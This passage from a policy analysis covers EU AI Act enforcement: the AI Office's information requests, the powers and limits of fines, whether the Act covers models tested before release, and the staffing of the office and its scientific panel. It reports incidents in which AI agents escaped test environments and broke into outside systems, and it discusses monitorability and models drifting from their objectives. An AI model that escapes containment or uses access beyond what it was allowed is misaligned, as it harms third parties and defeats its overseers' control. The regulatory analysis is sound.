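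The European Commission can also reopen a case if it based the closure on incorrect, incomplete or misleading information. This power comes from its 2026 regulation on evaluations and fines, which took effect two weeks before the requests went out. The AI Office can learn about false answers from people who work with AI providers, who can report possible violations through a secure tool it launched when enforcement began. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) describes this tool and separate complaint channels for the public and for companies that build products on general-purpose models.

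Missing answers are harder to deal with. In other areas of EU law, the Commission can charge a company a penalty for each day it fails to answer. Article 101 mentions such periodic payments in its rules on setting the amount of a penalty, and the 2026 regulation mentions them in its time limits. But neither text clearly gives the Commission the power to impose them. The Commission may have to rely on the threat of a single fine, which gives a company less reason to answer quickly once it has missed the deadline.

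#### What the Commission could require

If the answers reveal a problem, the Commission's options depend on which duty the company has neglected. Under Article 93, it can require a provider to comply with Articles 53 and 54, which cover documentation, copyright, the summary of training content and the appointment of a representative. For example, it could tell a company to publish a missing summary without testing the model first.

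Article 93 gives the Commission less direct power to enforce the safety duties in Article 55. The Commission can require a company to reduce a systemic risk only after an evaluation has raised serious and substantiated concern. Suppose a company's answers show that dozens of employees can copy its most advanced model onto a personal laptop. The Commission could not use this provision to order better security based on those answers alone. It would have to evaluate the model first, fine the company for breaching Article 55, or restrict the model's availability, which may be disproportionate.

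The company would probably agree to fix such a weakness during talks with the AI Office. If a provider of a systemic-risk model offers to reduce a risk during a formal dialogue, the Commission can make the promise legally binding and end the matter. This is quicker than an evaluation, and the Commission can reopen proceedings if the company breaks its promise. But it works only if the company is willing to make an adequate offer, and officials need enough technical knowledge to judge the offer.

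#### The procedure before a fine

Before fining a provider, the Commission must send it preliminary findings and let it respond. The 2026 regulation gives the provider at least 21 days to submit a written response of up to 50 pages, not counting annexes of evidence. A provider can ask to extend this deadline, or the deadline for an information request, if it gives reasons before the deadline passes. The Commission then considers whether an extension would harm the investigation.

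When the Commission sets a fine, it considers how serious the infringement was, how long it lasted, and any commitments the company made under the Code of Practice. On appeal, the Court of Justice can cancel, reduce or increase the fine.

The Commission normally has five years to impose a fine, counted from the infringement or, if the infringement is continuing, from the day it ends. Each information request about the infringement restarts the five years, but the total cannot exceed ten years, not counting time spent in court. The August requests may therefore have given the Commission more time to act on infringements it was already investigating.

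The Commission may also be able to fine companies for breaching procedural duties, such as the duty to notify it of a model above the compute threshold. Article 101 covers infringements of the Act's "relevant provisions", and the Future of Life Institute argues that these probably include procedural duties. If so, a company whose answer reveals an unreported model could be fined even if the model is safe. The Court of Justice has not yet decided the question.

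### Did the panel contribute to the August requests?

The panel had been in office for twelve weeks when the AI Office sent the requests. The Commission said in its early August announcement on the start of enforcement that the panel had only recently held its first meeting. The only requests to which the Commission has said the panel contributed are the later ones to OpenAI and Anthropic.

The AI Office did not need the panel's help, and the copyright questions followed from gaps officials had already noticed. A formal request from the panel seems unlikely, because a rapporteur would have needed the approval of 20 members within weeks of the first meeting. Individual members could have commented informally on the safety questions without a public record.

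One panel member, the Oxford computer scientist Alessandro Abate, did have a formal role at the AI Office by then. The Commission announced his appointment as lead scientific adviser in August. The announcement does not connect him to the information requests, mention his seat on the panel or explain how he would separate the two roles. The independence test covers only ties to AI providers, so it does not rule out a position at the AI Office. But the ban on taking instructions is harder to enforce for someone who also advises the office that receives the panel's work.

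In an October interview with Reuters, Virkkunen said that regulators were giving companies guidance on how to evaluate their models and how long this should take, and that the panel's recommendations would inform this process. She was describing future advice on testing, and Reuters does not connect it to the August questions or the answers to them.

### What has come of the answers?

Virkkunen told Reuters on 9 October that she was assessing the companies' responses, so at least some had answered within about six weeks. The Commission has not disclosed how many answered, whether any asked for more time, or what it learned. By early December, it had not announced any formal proceedings, fines or required measures based on the August requests.

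This silence does not show that the answers were satisfactory. The Commission can continue talks with a company or send it further questions without announcing either, and checking more than 30 sets of answers would take time even if all of them were complete. At the start of September, Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier still described the requests as part of a continuing dialogue with the companies.

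The results of the copyright questions should be easier to see. Anyone can check whether a company that had no training summary in August has one now, and how detailed it is. The safety answers are much harder for outsiders to check, because companies have good reason to keep the details of their security secret.

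## What has the panel done about the loss-of-control incidents of 2026?

The panel discussed the incidents with Commission vice-president Henna Virkkunen on 9 October 2026 and later contributed to the questions that the AI Office sent to OpenAI and Anthropic. By early December the panel had not published any findings. The Commission was still assessing the companies' answers, and lawyers disagreed about whether the AI Act covers a model that escapes while its developer is testing it.

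### The incidents

In July, OpenAI disclosed that an AI agent, a model that uses software tools to carry out tasks, had escaped from a test and broken into Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models and datasets. The Next Web called this the first documented case of an agent leaving its test environment and attacking another company's live systems. Tech Policy Press reported that the agent ran on two OpenAI models. According to Euronews, the incident also affected customers in the EU. The same month, Anthropic disclosed that a Claude model had gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations during testing. *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough* (Soares, 2026) describes two more cases. In May, OpenAI models escaped from a test and interacted with RubyGems, a software package service. On 18 September, Google reported that a Gemini model had accessed three companies' systems during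 a cybersecurity test.

### The special meeting of 9 October

The European Commission's page on the panel lists three subjects for the special meeting: the loss-of-control incidents, how well models can be monitored, and recursive self-improvement, in which AI improves AI.

Monitorability is how well people can tell what a model is doing and why. Many models write out their reasoning before they act, and a company can check this reasoning for signs that something is wrong. If a model stops writing it out, or if the written reasoning no longer matches the model's behaviour, staff can still see its actions but may not understand them in time to intervene.

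The second and third subjects affect how likely the first is to happen again. If a company cannot monitor a model well, it may not notice when the model escapes. A model that does AI research works inside the company, often before release, and has access to code and computers that ordinary users don't.

Virkkunen opened the meeting by describing the AI Office's first requests for information, made in August. According to *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026), she said the security questions covered whether companies run their models in environments the models cannot break out of. She had not mentioned containment in her August interview with Euractiv.

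According to Bot Mutiny's summary of a Euronews report, the experts warned her that leading companies were investing in ever more powerful models despite inadequate cybersecurity and safety practices. They were concerned that many incidents might be going unreported, and said that more capable models tended to drift further from their design objectives.

These warnings are not formal conclusions of the panel. The summary does not name the experts or describe a vote, and the Commission has not published an opinion from the meeting. The concern about unreported incidents has the clearest public evidence behind it. According to Soares, the Commission has acknowledged that OpenAI did not submit the report the AI Act required on the RubyGems incident. Outsiders will find it harder to check whether more capable models drift further from their objectives, because companies publish much less than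 they see in tests.

### What Virkkunen told Reuters

In a Reuters interview on 9 October, Virkkunen also said that Europe was "well equipped" to deal with the safety of very capable models because the AI Act covers their whole life cycle, according to The News International's *Is Europe ready for rogue AI?* (2026). Dunya News reports that she rejected complaints from some technology companies that the rules were already outdated. In her view, lawmakers had prepared for new developments by requiring risk assessments, the involvement of outside experts and continued monitoring.

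The guidance on model testing that she described in the same interview, which the panel's recommendations are meant to inform, also covers how long tests should take. Companies are sensitive about this because every extra week can delay a release. According to Uuk's summary, the Financial Times reported in November that Brussels was warning that fierce competition was leading to the release of powerful models without enough safety testing. A recommendation from the panel would give the AI Office an independent standard for judging a company's schedule. It would not be binding, and the Act sets no minimum testing period, so a company that tested for less time than the panel recommended would not automatically break the law.

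### Does the Act cover a model that escapes during testing?

Five days after the interview, Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) questioned whether the Act covers models that escape from a test. Both companies' incidents happened during testing, before the models were on the EU market. Barry Scannell, a partner at the law firm William Fry, told Euronews that the Act "very clearly doesn't apply" to development and testing.

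The Act contains support for both positions:

| Provision | What it provides | Whom it helps |
|---|---|---|
| Article 2(8) | The Act does not apply to research, testing or development of a model before it is on the market | The companies |
| Article 3(63) | The definition of a general-purpose model leaves out models used for research, development or prototyping before release | The companies |
| Article 3(9) and (10) | A company places a model on the market when it first supplies it for distribution or use in the EU as part of a commercial activity | The companies |
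| Article 55(1)(b) | Providers must assess and reduce systemic risks from a model's development, as well as from its release and use | The Commission |
| Recitals 110 and 114 | Systemic risks can arise throughout a model's life cycle, and providers should take appropriate measures throughout it | The Commission |

Article 2(8) is the companies' best argument because the exclusion applies regardless of how dangerous the model is or whether the test goes wrong. The same paragraph makes an exception for "testing in real world conditions", a term the Act uses for temporary trials of an AI system outside a laboratory, for the system's intended purpose. An agent that breaks out of a closed test is not part of such a trial, even if it reaches real companies.

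The Commission told Soares that providers of advanced models must assess and reduce systemic risks, including loss of control, throughout a model's life cycle, from the start of its large pre-training run until its retirement. Article 55 supports this because it covers risks from development, which a provider cannot address if it starts only on the day of release. But Article 55 applies only to providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk, and a model still in development may not legally be a general-purpose model yet.

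The Commission has the strongest case when the company releases the model in the EU. The company must then meet the duties in Article 55, which include assessing risks from the model's development. The Commission's guidelines also count later versions that a provider develops from one large pre-training run as the same model. If an escaped version came from the same run as a model that EU customers could already use, the Commission could argue that the test was part of a released model's life cycle. It would have a much weaker case against a company that abandoned the model after the test.

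#### The Commission's "escaped virus" argument

A Commission official took a narrower position than Virkkunen, telling Euronews anonymously, "We won't enforce in the testing phase." In the official's view, the Act becomes enforceable if a model escapes from testing and then affects the EU market, as happened with Hugging Face. Bot Mutiny reports that the Commission compares this to a virus escaping from a laboratory.

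The comparison is a good argument for such a rule, but it does not show that the AI Act contains one. The Act's obligations depend on a company supplying a model, and a company that loses control of a model has not supplied it. Scannell called it "a bit of a stretch" to say that an escaped agent had been put into service. The Act defines putting a system into service as supplying it for first use, or using it oneself, for its intended purpose, which supports his view.

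The Commission might do better with its existing position that a model used only inside a company counts as being on the market if it is used in a process that affects the rights of people in the EU. An agent that copied EU customers' personal data during a test might meet that condition. The Commission would still have to persuade a court that an accident during a test counts as this kind of use, despite the exclusion in Article 2(8).

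#### What other experts think

Gianmarco Gori, a legal researcher at Vrije Universiteit Brussel, told Soares that there was no clear consensus on how the AI Office's powers apply to models still in testing. He described the Act as product legislation, built around the moment a product reaches the market. He also mentioned the EU's Product Liability Directive, which lets manufacturers argue that a product left their control against their will. He said it is unclear whether that argument is enough for AI or whether regulators should examine what the company did to prevent the escape.

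Brando Benifei, a lead negotiator on the Act for the European Parliament, believes the Commission already has the legal powers it needs. He told Soares that the AI Office could obtain access to models, evaluate them, require companies to reduce risks, and restrict or recall dangerous models "placed on the EU market". The condition that a model be placed on the EU market is in dispute.

Harshvardhan Pandit, a researcher at Trinity College Dublin, suggested checking whether companies keep their commitments under the Code of Practice. OpenAI and Anthropic have promised to reassess risks after serious incidents, report cyber incidents and add safeguards when risks are no longer acceptable. The Commission could examine how a company responded to an escape without first proving that the escaped model was on the market, which would avoid part of the dispute. But the Code is voluntary, so the Commission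 would still have to find a breach of the Act before it could impose a fine.

Pandit also pointed out that the power to restrict a model is weak because the provider can reply that it has shut the model down and now uses a different one. He thought regulators should clarify what they could require to prevent further incidents, such as limits on a model's internet access until the provider has fixed the safety problem.

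#### The incidents happened before the Commission could impose fines

The dates are another problem for the Commission, because OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed the incidents in July and the Commission could not fine providers until 2 August. The duties in Article 55 already applied, so a company could have broken the law before then, but a court might reject a fine for conduct that ended before fines were available. The Commission would have a stronger case if it could show a failure that continued into August, such as a flawed risk assessment that the company never corrected or an incident report that it never sent.

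Virkkunen's statement that the Act covers a model's whole life cycle is therefore too broad. It reasonably describes a provider's obligations for a model it releases, but the Act doesn't clearly cover every model a company trains. The Commission is in a stronger position when it only asks for information. OpenAI and Anthropic both have other models on the EU market, and what went wrong in a test can help the Commission judge whether the companies manage the risks of those models properly.

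### The questions to OpenAI and Anthropic

Both companies had voluntarily given the AI Office documents about the incidents. The AI Office found them insufficient and sent formal requests for information, Euronews reported on 14 October. On 25 November the European Commission confirmed that it had sent requests to the two companies and that the panel had contributed questions since its special meeting. The companies had to answer on three points:

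- all instances in which their models had breached containment;
- whether these breaches had affected the EU;
- what they had changed in their risk assessment and their safety and security practices as a result.

According to the news site Rapporteur, as summarised by Uuk, the Commission wanted information about a fourth subject: reports that new frontier models were becoming technically harder to monitor.

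The first question matches the experts' concern about unreported incidents, since it covers every breach, including those the companies had never made public. A company that left one out could be fined for an incomplete answer, even if the courts decided that the Act did not cover the original test. What companies must report depends on how the requests define a breach of containment, which the Commission has not made public. One company might count only cases where a model reached another organisation, while another might include every time a model got around a restriction inside the company's own network.

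The answers to the second question could determine whether the Commission can go further. The Commission's argument about escaped models depends on an effect on the EU market. That effect is easier to show for Hugging Face, which has customers in the EU, than for Anthropic's three cases, because public reports do not establish whether any of the organisations involved is in the EU.

The third question, about what the companies have changed, is forward-looking. It also fits the Commission's powers better than a question about blame, because the companies' current practices affect models that people in the EU already use.

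#### Which questions came from the panel?

The Commission has not said which questions came from the panel. The question about monitoring is the most likely, because monitorability was one of the three subjects of the 9 October meeting and Virkkunen had not mentioned it when she described the August requests. But AI Office staff were following the same developments and could have written the question themselves. None of the public accounts of the requests mentions recursive self-improvement, the meeting's third subject.

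The Commission does not say whether the panel used the formal Article 91(3) procedure. It says the panel "contributed questions", which suggests a less formal process in which the AI Office decided to write to the companies and panel members suggested questions.

The timing leaves it somewhat unclear whether the AI Office sent one set of requests or two. Euronews reported that the office had already sent requests by 14 October. If these included the panel's questions, members had at most five days after the special meeting to propose them. Rapporteur later reported that the Commission was asking for additional information, so the AI Office may have sent one set of questions by mid-October and a second set, with the panel's contributions, afterwards. This explanation fits the reports better, although Bloomberg dated the requests to October without mentioning two rounds.

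#### A possible formal investigation

On 4 December, Bloomberg reported, citing people familiar with the matter, that the Commission was preparing formal investigations of both companies and could open them that month or in January (summarised in Stanciuc, 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*). The sources said that the incidents could count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research. Such a case would rest on Article 55, and the companies would probably invoke Article 2(8) in their defence.

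The Commission did not confirm the plan. A spokesperson told Bloomberg that it had only sent requests for information and was assessing the replies from OpenAI and Anthropic. This does not show that the replies were complete or that the panel has helped to assess them.

The Commission has not announced similar questions to Google about the Gemini incident, but it may have sent some without a public announcement, as it did to most recipients of the August requests.

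### The November meeting and the five areas of work

The panel held its second regular meeting on 23 November, in Brussels and online. Members had not met in person before, so the first regular meeting must have been online. It took place between the appointments on 1 June and the Commission's announcement on enforcement in early August, but the Commission's accounts don't give its exact date or agenda.

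On the morning of 23 November, the AI Office updated members on its first enforcement actions. In the afternoon, members discussed what their initial work should cover in five areas: evaluations, cyber risk, harmful manipulation and socio-technical risks, CBRN (chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear) risks, and loss of control. Socio-technical risks depend on how people and institutions use a model as well as on the model itself.

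The last four areas closely follow the Code of Practice, which requires signatories to assess each systemic-risk model for cyber offence, harmful manipulation, CBRN risks and loss of control. The panel's advice could therefore help the AI Office judge the reports that signatories already send it. Socio-technical risks go beyond the four risks in the Code and give the panel's lawyers and social scientists a clearer role.

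Experts told Tech Policy Press that the Hugging Face incident illustrated both a loss of control over advanced AI and the use of models for cyberattacks. If separate groups of panel members work on these subjects, they will need to coordinate. Otherwise, one group may study how the agent escaped while the other studies what it did afterwards. A test of hacking skill alone would also not show whether a model stays within the limits its operators set.

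Monitorability and recursive self-improvement could both come under loss of control on the November list, though neither is listed as a separate area. The AI Office has not dropped recursive self-improvement. Uuk reports that the office's update to the Advisory Forum on 16 November covered incidents and the automation of AI research and development.

The list also leaves out the measurement of training compute, one of the eight kinds of expertise in the call for applications. The five areas describe only the panel's initial work, so it may take this up later. For now, the panel is giving priority to what models can do and how companies control them over which models belong in the systemic-risk category. That order makes sense after a year of escapes, but the AI Office will soon need advice on classification too.

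The panel plans to develop this work closely with the AI Office over the coming months. The Commission has not announced who will lead each area, when members will finish or what they will publish.

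## Does the EU have the people and expertise to check what AI companies say?

The EU has access to enough expertise to judge whether a company's safety claims are plausible, but it probably has too few people to test many of them itself. About 40 people work in the AI Office's safety unit. The panel adds 60 specialists, who advise part-time alongside other jobs. They can tell officials which claims look doubtful and how to test them, but the testing requires permanent staff, computing power and access to the companies' models.

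### How much time the panel adds

The European Commission's call for experts asked panel members to attend meetings regularly, prepare for them and comment on drafts. The Implementing Regulation also requires members to put in the effort their tasks need and meet the deadlines in the panel's rules of procedure. Neither document sets a number of hours. An unofficial online forum post, *The European Commission Seeks Experts for Its AI Scientific Panel*, described the role as less than a full-time job, with occasional tasks and deadlines.

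A team for a task has at most three members. If each of the five areas members discussed in November became one task, the teams would occupy at most 15 of the 60 members. The rest could still comment, vote and start work of their own without pay.

Suppose the 15 each spend four days a month on their tasks, and the other 45 each spend one day on meetings and drafts. That makes 105 days a month, about as much as five full-time officials working 20 days each. If all 60 members gave four days, that would make 240 days, or 12 officials. These numbers are invented, but a panel of people with other jobs is unlikely to add much more than that.

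Working days are a poor measure of what a specialist contributes, though. An expert on biological weapons might need only an afternoon to spot a flaw in a company's test that a team of generalists would miss.

Requests from national authorities would take up some of the experts' time. Under the provision on ai-act-law.eu, member states may have to pay for the experts' help at the same rate as the European Commission. In the regulation's preamble, the Commission commits to reviewing the limit of 60 experts based on experience, so a later panel could be larger.

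### What the experts earn

The regulation provides for "adequate remuneration" for members but sets no amount, referring instead to Article 237 of the EU's Financial Regulation, which covers outside experts. CINEA, the agency that manages EU funding for climate and infrastructure projects, pays experts hired under that article up to €450 a day, according to its *Experts* page. The European Commission's funding portal lists the same daily rate, and €225 for half a day. Panel members probably earn about the same, though these rates are not specific to the panel.

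At €450 a day, a task that takes three people ten days each would cost the Commission €13,500 in fees. Money is therefore unlikely to limit the panel's work. But the rate may limit who can do it, because a self-employed evaluator may lose income by accepting a long task, while a salaried professor can treat the fee as a supplement.

Contracts on the funding portal also set a maximum total fee. If the panel's contracts do the same, a member whose task was planned for ten days but took fifteen could work the last five unpaid.

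### How many people the AI Office has

In June 2026, Commission vice-president Henna Virkkunen told the European Parliament that the AI Office had more than 140 staff, including over 40 in its AI safety unit. Most of the unit's staff had technical backgrounds, particularly in cybersecurity, according to Pisonero Hernández in *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office*. After revelations about Anthropic's Mythos model, Piotr Müller, a Polish member of the Parliament, had asked whether the EU had the technical capacity to enforce its rules.

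Other counts are close to Virkkunen's. *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) reported 36 people in the unit that would use the new enforcement powers. The New York Times reported about 40 in the AI safety unit in late September, according to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026). The small difference could come from departures, or from whether the count includes administrative staff.

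*EU to crack down on AI deepfakes, illicit imagery and hacking* (McNeil, 2026), an Associated Press article from 31 July, is harder to reconcile with the other reports. It said the AI Office was adding 38 people to monitor AI companies. If all of them had joined the safety unit in August, the unit would have had nearly 80 staff by late September, about twice what the New York Times found. Some may not have started by then, or may have gone to other units. The Associated Press could also have mistaken the existing team for a new one.

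In November 2025, MLex's *EU's AI Office seeks over 50 staff to support centralized operations* reported that the Commission's AI Office wanted to recruit 53 more people. They would help centralise enforcement of the Act and run a regulatory sandbox, a supervised setting where companies can try out AI systems. At least some of them would therefore work on something other than the most advanced models.

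Forty people is a small team for the work the AI Office has taken on since August. It has to assess companies' answers, follow up on incidents at OpenAI and Anthropic, and read safety documents from the Code's signatories. This work leaves officials less time to test models.

The AI Office can get some help from elsewhere in the EU. ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, supports the Commission department that includes the office, and Anthropic has offered the agency access to Mythos. Before August 2026, the EU depended on such offers. The Commission can now require access, but it still needs people with the expertise to use it.

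#### The lead scientific adviser

The AI Office went a long time without senior scientific staff. It opened in mid-2024 without a chief scientific adviser or head of AI safety, according to Agence Europe's *Two positions still to be filled on Commission’s AI Office* (2024). The Centre for Future Generations complained in *The EU AI Office needs top scientific talent, not familiar faces* that both posts were still empty more than 100 days into the office's setup. Alessandro Abate was appointed lead scientific adviser more than two years after the office opened.

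Abate can help the office choose methods, recruit testers and recognise weak evidence from a company, but he cannot run a testing programme alone. As a panel member, he is likely to know which colleague to ask about a technical problem. He was already one of the Commission's 60 experts, so his appointment did not add to their number, although it probably gave the office more of his time.

### Compared with the UK's AI Security Institute

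The UK government's AI Security Institute, formerly the AI Safety Institute, tests advanced models itself. The available comparisons with the AI Office date from 2024 and 2025, and both bodies have changed since.

The institute started with £100 million (about $135 million) and the AI Office with €46.5 million (about $55 million), according to Transformer's 2025 article *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office*. The figures come from the Centre for Future Generations, a think tank that has pressed the AI Office to hire more scientists. They cover initial funding, not annual budgets, so they don't show what each body spends now.

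The UK institute also had more staff than the EU's AI Office. In an article from early 2025, Axel Voss, a member of the European Parliament, wrote that the institute had grown to more than 150 staff, all working on advanced AI. He counted about 85 in the AI Office, of whom only about 30 were implementing the AI Act. Even if the institute has not grown since, it is more than three times the size of the AI Office's safety unit in 2026.

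The UK also recruited specialists more easily. Less than three months after its founding, the institute had hired people with a combined 50 years of technical experience at leading AI companies, according to the Centre for Future Generations. Yoshua Bengio, now a member of the EU's panel, was on its advisory board. Ian Hogarth, the institute's chair, told Transformer that its structure freed it from much of the usual government bureaucracy. At least two people left the AI Office for the UK institute in 2025.

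The panel partly makes up for this by giving the AI Office access to people from independent testing organisations such as METR and Apollo Research, without having to persuade them to move to Brussels or become officials. But an institute with its own staff can assign a team to a new model on the day it gets access, whereas the AI Office has to find panel members who are available.

The EU has stronger legal powers than the UK institute, which relies on companies to cooperate voluntarily. The Commission can demand access to a model and fine a company that refuses. The two have different strengths, so there is a good case for them to work together. Virkkunen has called for closer cooperation among national AI safety organisations, according to Uuk's October newsletter. A shared test method would save the AI Office work even if confidentiality rules prevented the UK from sharing its results.

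### Criticism in autumn 2026

Voss renewed his criticism on a POLITICO podcast after the summer's incidents, although he is a political ally of Commission President Ursula von der Leyen and belongs to the same German party.

According to Uuk's summary of POLITICO's report, Voss said that the Commission's working methods did not suit a technology that changes so fast and that enforcement of the Act was "not on the level" he would like. He also accused the Commission of neglecting the question of who is liable when AI causes harm. The summary does not include a reply from the Commission. The nearest thing to a reply is Virkkunen's statement to Reuters on 9 October that Europe was "well equipped", but she was defending the law rather than the number of people enforcing it.

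In his 2025 article, long before the incidents, Voss called for more than 200 people to be implementing the rules by 2026. The AI Office had about 140 staff in total by June 2026, and many of them do other work, such as promoting the use of AI.

Voss's complaint about speed is partly fair. The Commission selected the panel slowly, which left members only two months to prepare before enforcement began. But the AI Office sent its first formal requests three weeks after it gained the power to do so, and it had held its powers for only about two months when Voss spoke. An investigation of a large company would normally take longer than that, however many people worked on it.

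In September, the New York Times reported, based on more than 20 interviews, that staff and budget shortages had hampered enforcement of the Act, that worries about competitiveness had slowed it, and that the AI Office was still building the technical knowledge it needed. Some of the delays it described concern the separate rules for high-risk AI systems. EU lawmakers chose to postpone those rules, so more staff in the safety unit would not have prevented these delays.

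Eight think tanks and dozens of experts asked the Commission in an open letter to increase its enforcement team from 36 people to 160 by 2030, according to AI Founders' *EU AI Act má 36 úředníků* (2026), a short article on a Czech website. That would make the team roughly the size of the UK institute in early 2025. AI Founders expects the AI Office to act mostly on complaints until then, instead of checking companies systematically.

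This seems likely for smaller providers. Forty people should be enough for regular contact with the few companies that have the most advanced models, but not for repeated independent tests of every important version.

### What the November open letter asks for

A second open letter, from November 2026, focuses on what the AI Office can verify. The Future Society, CeSIA and Pour Demain, three non-profits that work on AI policy and safety, addressed it to the European Council, which brings together the leaders of the member states. Its supporters include the computer scientist Stuart Russell and two members of the European Parliament, Reinier van Lanschot and Lukas Sieper.

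According to Uuk's summary, the signatories believe that risks changed fundamentally in 2026. They point to the cyberattack abilities of the latest models, especially Mythos, and to incidents in which AI systems escaped control and attacked European IT systems. They want the Commission to be ready to follow its information requests with evaluations, fines and the removal of models from the market. They also want the EU to support Canada's proposal for an international Technology Stability Board for AI. They argue that their proposals would benefit European companies.

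The signatories' main argument about capacity is that the Act's strictest duties depend on what providers report about themselves. A provider calculates its own training compute, tests its own model, decides whether an event counts as a serious incident and then informs the AI Office. The signatories want the EU to be able to verify these claims, especially those about compute and test results.

OpenAI's missing report on the RubyGems incident supports them. Self-reporting works badly if the authority learns of an incident only when the company or the victim chooses to disclose it.

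The Commission has the power to evaluate models so that it does not have to rely on what companies say, but this works only if the Commission uses that power. A company that expects few independent tests has less reason to be careful about what it reports.

The panel's vice-chair, Nicolas Moës, has led The Future Society, which links the panel to the letter. He should therefore not lead any panel task on how much verification the AI Office needs, though the link does not make the letter's argument wrong.

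### Which claims could the panel help to check?

Panel members can do most of the reading, reasoning and test design. They are much less suited to work that requires continuous attention, secure equipment or an official's legal authority.

| What a company reports | What panel members could do | What else the AI Office would need |
|---|---|---|
| Training compute | Choose a method of calculation and check whether the result is plausible | Records of chip use, and staff to compare them with electricity or cloud bills |
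| Results of safety tests | Find weaknesses in the method and design a better test | Access to the model, computing power and engineers to run the test |
| Number of containment breaches | Define a breach and suggest where unreported ones might appear | System logs, interviews with employees and reports from whistleblowers |
| Protection against theft of the model | Advise on what good security looks like | Security specialists who can inspect or attack the company's defences |
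| Monitoring after release | Recommend warning signs to look for | Permanent staff who follow each model and its updates |

Some of these needs are easier to meet. McNeil reported that the Commission reserves the right to interview AI companies' staff during investigations. The Commission also already has a secure tool for whistleblowers. Either could reveal an incident that a company left out of its report. An interview needs only a few well-prepared officials, and a panel member could help them write the questions.

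Test results show where the panel's help ends. Suppose a company reports that its model completed only 5% of a set of hacking tasks, and concludes that the model poses little cyber risk. A panel member reads the report and notices that the model had one attempt at each task. A real attacker could try many times. If every attempt had an independent 5% chance of success, the chance of at least one success in 20 attempts would be:

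1 − 0.95^20 ≈ 0.64, or 64%

The member has found a serious problem without running the model. But the true figure could be far from 64%, because repeated attempts at the same task are not independent. The model might complete one task in 20 every time and always fail at the other 19, so extra attempts would not help. To find out, someone has to run the test again with more attempts, and perhaps with better tools and without the model's safeguards.

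If the company provides a fast enough connection to the model, a small team could test it from Brussels. If the test requires a copy of the model itself, the AI Office needs a secure computing cluster large enough to run it and engineers who can operate the cluster. Testers would have to repeat the work for later versions, since a result from March may no longer hold after an update in June.

Compute claims are different because the AI Office can check them against the company's records without running the model. But a company that wanted to hide a training run would leave it out of those records. Continuous monitoring of computing clusters might reveal the run, but that work needs permanent staff.

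The Commission could also pay outside organisations to test models, which would be quicker than recruiting dozens of engineers. The AI Office would still need people who can specify the work and recognise a poor result. Panel members could help with both, as long as they do not work for an organisation competing for the contract.
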